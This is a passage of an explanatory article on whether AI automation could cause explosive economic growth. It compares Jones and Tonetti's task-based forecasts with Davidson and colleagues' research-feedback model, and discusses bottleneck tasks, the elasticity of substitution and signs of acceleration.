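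(new Y)^ρ = (1−s) × (old Y)^ρ

Taking the root gives the gain:

new Y / old Y = (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) applies this calculation to software, which makes up about 2% of the American economy, and to half of all labour, which makes up about a third. The last row extends the calculation to all labour.

| Work made infinitely productive | Share of cost | Output if σ = 0.3 | If σ = 0.5 | If σ = 0.75 |
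|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| Half of all labour | 1/3 | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| All labour | 2/3 | 1.6 times | 3 times | 27 times |

The 2% figure for software is roughly the size of the software publishing industry. It leaves out programmers who work for banks, shops and manufacturers. But even if the true share were 5%, infinite software would raise output by only about 5% when σ is 0.5.

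The 19% gain from automating half of all labour is too low for another reason. The formula leaves out what the replaced workers do next. If they all moved into the jobs that AI can't do and were as good at them as the people already there, those jobs would have twice as many workers. With σ at 0.3, output would then rise by about 48%.

The formula also keeps the number of machines and buildings fixed, which makes the last row especially misleading as a forecast. If machines did all the work, including building more machines, growth would continue beyond the initial 60% rise, as the earlier calculations for automated industry show.

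### Dating automation with ChatGPT

Jones and Tonetti first use the task model to explain the past. They find that replacing a worker with a machine adds nothing to productivity on the day it happens. Suppose a clerk does a task for $20 and a machine could do it for $25. The owner waits until the machine's cost has fallen to $20, so the switch saves nothing at first. But if the machine's cost keeps falling 7% a year, the task costs less than $10 a decade later. The gain comes from moving work from people to machines, which improve faster.

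To measure this, Jones and Tonetti needed to know when machines had taken over each task. They used ChatGPT's Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, after considering hiring research assistants to search the literature. They asked it for a list of essential tasks that people could in principle do in each industry. The car industry's list had 100 tasks, such as assembling engines and fitting windscreens. They then asked it how far machines had taken over each task at ten-year intervals.

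For American business as a whole, the share of automated tasks rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. Each year, machines took over about 1.7% of the tasks people were still doing, which Jones and Tonetti call the automation rate. They estimate that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. If companies had automated no more tasks after 1950, at least 87% of the productivity growth since then would not have happened, even with the same improvements in the machines.

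These results depend heavily on ChatGPT's answers, and Jones and Tonetti call the measurement "heroic". If the true automation rate was half the estimate, the data show only that machines improved at least 0.1 points a year faster than people, which is a nearly uninformative lower bound. The rate could easily be wrong because every task on a list counts equally, so dividing one automated job into five tasks would make an industry look more automated. Jones and Tonetti plan to repeat the exercise many times to see how much the answers vary.

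They set σ at 0.3, mostly based on studies of how easily machines replace workers in general. Spending on computers provides some independent support. The computing power in use has grown enormously, but the share of American business income spent on it has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If computers could easily replace other inputs, that share should have risen as computers got cheaper.

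### From 2.5% growth to an explosion

The forecasting half of the paper adds a feedback loop. Part of output pays for research, which improves machines. Better machines take over more tasks in both research and production, which raises output and, with it, spending on research.

In the slower of the two scenarios, AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950. Growth per person rises from 2% a year to 2.5% in 2075. In 2060, people are only 13% richer than they would have been if growth had stayed at 2%.

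In the faster scenario, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they did in the computer industry, which is 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people instead of 3.6. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and nears 10% in 2040, and income becomes infinite just before 2060. Growth starts at 4.2%, about twice the actual rate, so even the scenario's starting point differs from today's economy.

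Each scenario has three versions, which differ in whether some tasks will always need people. If 3% of tasks do, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people get better at their work. If machines can eventually do everything, growth explodes. In the middle version, some human work always remains, but it shrinks towards zero. In the slow scenario, growth looks the same in all three versions for the next 75 years, so nobody could use growth figures from that time to work out which version was right.

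The middle version has a threshold like the ones for AI research. Growth explodes if this number is above 1:

(people's yearly improvement + automation rate/(1−σ)) / growth rate of the economy

For the slow scenario, it is (0.5% + 1.7%/0.7)/3%, or about 0.98. An automation rate of 1.8% instead of 1.7% would put it above 1, so the slow scenario is poor evidence against an eventual explosion. Jones and Tonetti calculate that even at 1.7%, growth would eventually reach 19% a year. Their result is better evidence that the acceleration would take a long time, because the feedback is barely strong enough to sustain itself near the threshold.

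Jones uses driverless cars to illustrate how long the last tasks can take to automate. In 2005, a driverless car finished a desert race organised by DARPA, an American defence research agency, but more than 20 years later most drivers are still human.

### Is the pace simply taken from the past?

Critics object most to the automation rate. It can rise in the model, but its starting level and its response to new ideas are based on decades when machines could do only narrow tasks. Reducing people's share of tasks from 19% to 5% would take 79 years at a rate of 1.7% a year, but less than seven years at 20%.

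Bayesian Investor, a blogger who wrote about the paper in July 2026, thinks AI broke the old trend about a decade ago, when systems began to transfer what they had learned from one task to another. The data end between 2017 and 2023, depending on the industry, which is too early to show much of this change. He expects general-purpose robots to match people at most physical work by about 2030 and the economy to be growing by at least 30% a year by 2040. In a later version of the model, growth in the fastest scenario reaches 13% a year by then. He thinks the model would produce growth rates like his if it used his assumptions about robots.

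That is probably true, but the disagreement is then about robots, and a date of 2030 looks optimistic given how unreliable they still are. Even so, the criticism shows that the slow scenario mostly describes what would happen if AI resembled earlier machines, without giving evidence that it does.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, makes several further objections. One is that new ideas in the model improve machines at every automated task together, whereas real inventors would have a strong incentive to work on whichever task was limiting growth. The drug-market studies support this, since companies did more research where they expected more sales. But inventors had the same incentive throughout the period that Jones and Tonetti measured, so the historical automation rate presumably already includes much of its effect. Nursing and childcare, for example,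 have long been expensive, and machines still do little of either.

Coey also objects that the model has no separate loop in which AI improves AI, because it combines all ideas in one stock. He suggests adding "digital workers" as an input that companies can accumulate separately from ordinary machines. The model could already treat digital workers as a kind of machine, so the main change would be how quickly they multiply and improve. Coey admits that suggesting such extensions is much easier than building them.

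### How fast can the economy grow past its slow tasks?

The effect of the automation rate is easiest to see when machines are so good at their tasks that only human work limits output. If machines then take over half of the remaining human tasks, each task still left to people can have twice as many workers. The gain formula adds another factor of 1.35 when σ is 0.3, because half of what was holding output back has gone. Output therefore rises 2.7-fold each time the number of human tasks halves. In general:

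growth of output per worker = automation rate/(1−σ)

With a rate of 1.7% and a σ of 0.3, growth is about 2.4% a year, close to America's historical rate. The table gives continuously compounded growth rates for other cases.

| Human tasks taken over each year | Time until half are gone | Growth if σ = 0.3 | Growth if σ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (American business since 1950) | 41 years | 2.4% | 5.7% |
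| 4.2% (computer industry) | 17 years | 6% | 14% |
| 18% | 4 years | 26% | 60% |

Raising σ from 0.3 to 0.7 increases growth 2.3-fold, but raising the automation rate from 1.7% to 18% increases it more than tenfold. If ChatGPT's dates are roughly right, the first row also gives a reason to prefer a low σ, because at 0.7 the American economy would have grown more than twice as fast as it did.

A growth rate of 26%, compounded continuously, comes to about 30% a year, which Erdil and Besiroglu call explosive. It requires machines to take over half of people's remaining tasks every four years. Growth stays at that rate unless automation gets faster, so reaching infinity would take a rising automation rate or a date by which machines could do every task.

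### A condition for explosive growth

Davidson and colleagues start from AI research rather than the whole economy's past. They extend the standard research equation to several fields that make one another more productive. In their model, automating research strengthens two kinds of feedback. Technological feedback occurs when progress in one field speeds up research in others, as better chips do for software. Economic feedback occurs when higher output funds more research. Growth becomes explosive if the combined feedback is stronger than the tendency of ideas to get harder to find.

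As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose AI does all software research, r (the returns to research) is 0.8, and the amount of AI labour rises by 10%. Software eventually improves by 8%, so the same chips can do 8% more work. That is less than the original 10%, so each round of improvement is smaller than the last.

Now suppose AI also does 5% of the work in chip research, where r is 5. The extra AI labour raises research input there by 0.5%, and chips eventually improve by 2.5%. If AI does 5% of the work in the rest of the economy too, output rises by 0.5%, and companies that spend a fixed share of their income on chips buy 0.5% more of them. The original 10% increase now leads to a further 11%, and each round is bigger than the last. Neither chip research nor the rest of the economy comes close to sustaining an acceleration alone, but together they push the software loop over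 the threshold.

In this way, a simulation with only 5% automation outside software research can end in infinite growth. But being just over the threshold wouldn't produce that within six years, because weak feedback can take decades to show. The six-year result also needs a fast starting pace, which Davidson and his co-authors take from recent trends in AI.

The example assumes that σ is 1. With σ at 0.3, the contributions from outside software would soon stop, because people would still have to do the other 95% of the work. Infinite productivity in tasks that make up 5% of costs would raise output by only about 2%, according to the gain formula. Davidson and his co-authors find that such bottlenecks do not overturn their result "if task automation advances sufficiently fast". Speed matters because, in the growth formula, each halving of the human tasks raises the limit on output. If AI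 did 5% of the work outside software and never took over more, the economy would contribute very little to the loop.

### Why the answers are decades apart

| Assumption | Jones and Tonetti | Davidson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Today's economy | AI does all software research and 5% of other work |
| Source of the numbers | American industries since 1950 | Recent trends in AI progress |
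| How ideas help research | One stock of ideas raises output, which pays for research | Progress in one field also speeds up research in others |
| Slow tasks | σ of 0.3, with gradual automation | They don't prevent an explosion if automation is fast enough |
| Result | 2.5% growth in 2075, or infinite income just before 2060 | Infinite growth within six years |

Part of the gap exists because the calculations count from different dates. The six years begin when AI has taken over software research, which hasn't happened yet. If it happened in 2040, the explosion would come by 2046. That would still be earlier than in Jones and Tonetti's fast scenario, but the gap would be much smaller than the one between the headline numbers.

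Pessimistic assumptions about research on machines explain little of the rest. In Jones and Tonetti's slow scenario, machines improve by about 4.1% a year while research spending grows by 3%, so r for machines is about 1.4, which is higher than most estimates for AI software.

The pace of improvement matters much more. In Jones and Tonetti's model, letting machines improve at the computer industry's rate brings the explosion forward to before 2060. That rate is only about 10% a year, whereas AI algorithms become roughly three times as efficient each year. A model based on AI trends therefore assumes much faster improvement, although cheaper AI doesn't automatically take over more kinds of work.

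The remaining question is how quickly AI takes over human tasks, and the two papers draw on different evidence. By Anthropic's own ratings, the share of its research work not led by Claude fell by about a quarter between February and August 2026. American business took about 17 years to automate that large a share of its remaining tasks, at about 1.7% a year. The comparison overstates how fast AI automates work, since people still supervise the work that Claude leads, and research at an AI company is probably unusually easy for AI to take over. But it is still a reason not to treat 1.7% a year as the natural speed of automation. The slow forecast would be much more convincing if nurses, electricians and factory managers kept their tasks for decades after AI researchers had lost theirs.

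### Does all human work have to be automated?

Jones and Tonetti treat every task as essential, so a small group of human tasks can eventually hold back everything else. Their examples of work that may need people for decades include rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and playing professional sport. Unlike a shortage of professional athletes, a shortage of electricians could delay a chip factory.

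Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, divides work into two kinds and assumes that AI can do all economically valuable work with enough compute. Growth can't continue without *bottleneck work*, and the economy automates all of it as compute becomes plentiful. The economy can keep growing without automating the rest, called *supplementary work*, and people may keep some of it for themselves. Sport is probably a good example.

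Output then depends on the sum of compute and labour. Suppose an economy's workers produce as much as 100 units of compute, and its compute starts at 100 units and doubles every year. Output rises by 50% in the first year, because only the half that comes from compute doubles. After ten years, compute produces about 99.9% of output, and output nearly doubles every year. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, summarise the result as economic growth that no longer depends on human labour.

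Wages end up equal to the value of the compute needed to do the same work. If the compute needed to do an hour of an accountant's work could earn $15 elsewhere, no employer has a reason to pay the accountant more than $15 for that hour. People could still earn a decent wage if compute were valuable, but labour's share of national income would fall towards zero because compute keeps growing and the number of people doesn't.

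Restrepo's model describes where an economy ends up after AI can do everything, but doesn't forecast when that will happen. In that economy, the supply of compute limits growth. If chip factories and power stations let compute grow by 40% a year, output could eventually grow by about 40% a year, but no faster unless better software got more work out of each chip.

If machines made steel, chips and medicines almost free, people might spend most of their income on nursing, teaching and live performances. Those services would then dominate GDP, so measured economic growth could slow down even while technology continued to advance very quickly. Baumol's cost disease is therefore a stronger argument against explosive GDP growth than against explosive technological progress. It limits technology only where the slow human tasks are part of research or of making the equipment that research needs.

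### Does the economy show any signs of acceleration?

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus looked for early signs of a growth explosion driven by computers. He reasoned that such an explosion would require information technology to replace other inputs easily, with σ above 1. Capital owners' share of income should then rise, especially the share from computers and software, and growth in productivity and wages should accelerate. He found no such sign in five of his seven tests. The other two were positive, but on the trends he measured, the explosion was about a century away.

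Newer data are similarly mixed. Jones and Tonetti report that capital's share of American business income rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023, which fits an approaching growth explosion. However, the share of income paid to computers fell, which does not fit. Spending on AI data centres has since grown rapidly, so that share may rise again.

American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, through the arrival of electricity, engines and computers. Jones describes a view he calls pessimistic but possible, in which growth would have slowed without these inventions and AI is the next one needed to keep it at 2%. If this view is right, a technology can be very important without visibly accelerating growth.

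Tests like Nordhaus's could also miss an acceleration. In the middle version of Jones and Tonetti's slow scenario, growth speeds up while capital's share of income stays around 36%. Their fast scenario ends in an explosion even though σ is only 0.3, because machines eventually take over the tasks that were holding output back. So a low σ today rules out an explosion only if some essential tasks always need people.

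The automation rate would be a more direct sign to watch. By Jones and Tonetti's measure, it has fallen slightly since 2000 in American business as a whole but risen substantially in the software industry. The software data end in 2017, five years before ChatGPT's release.
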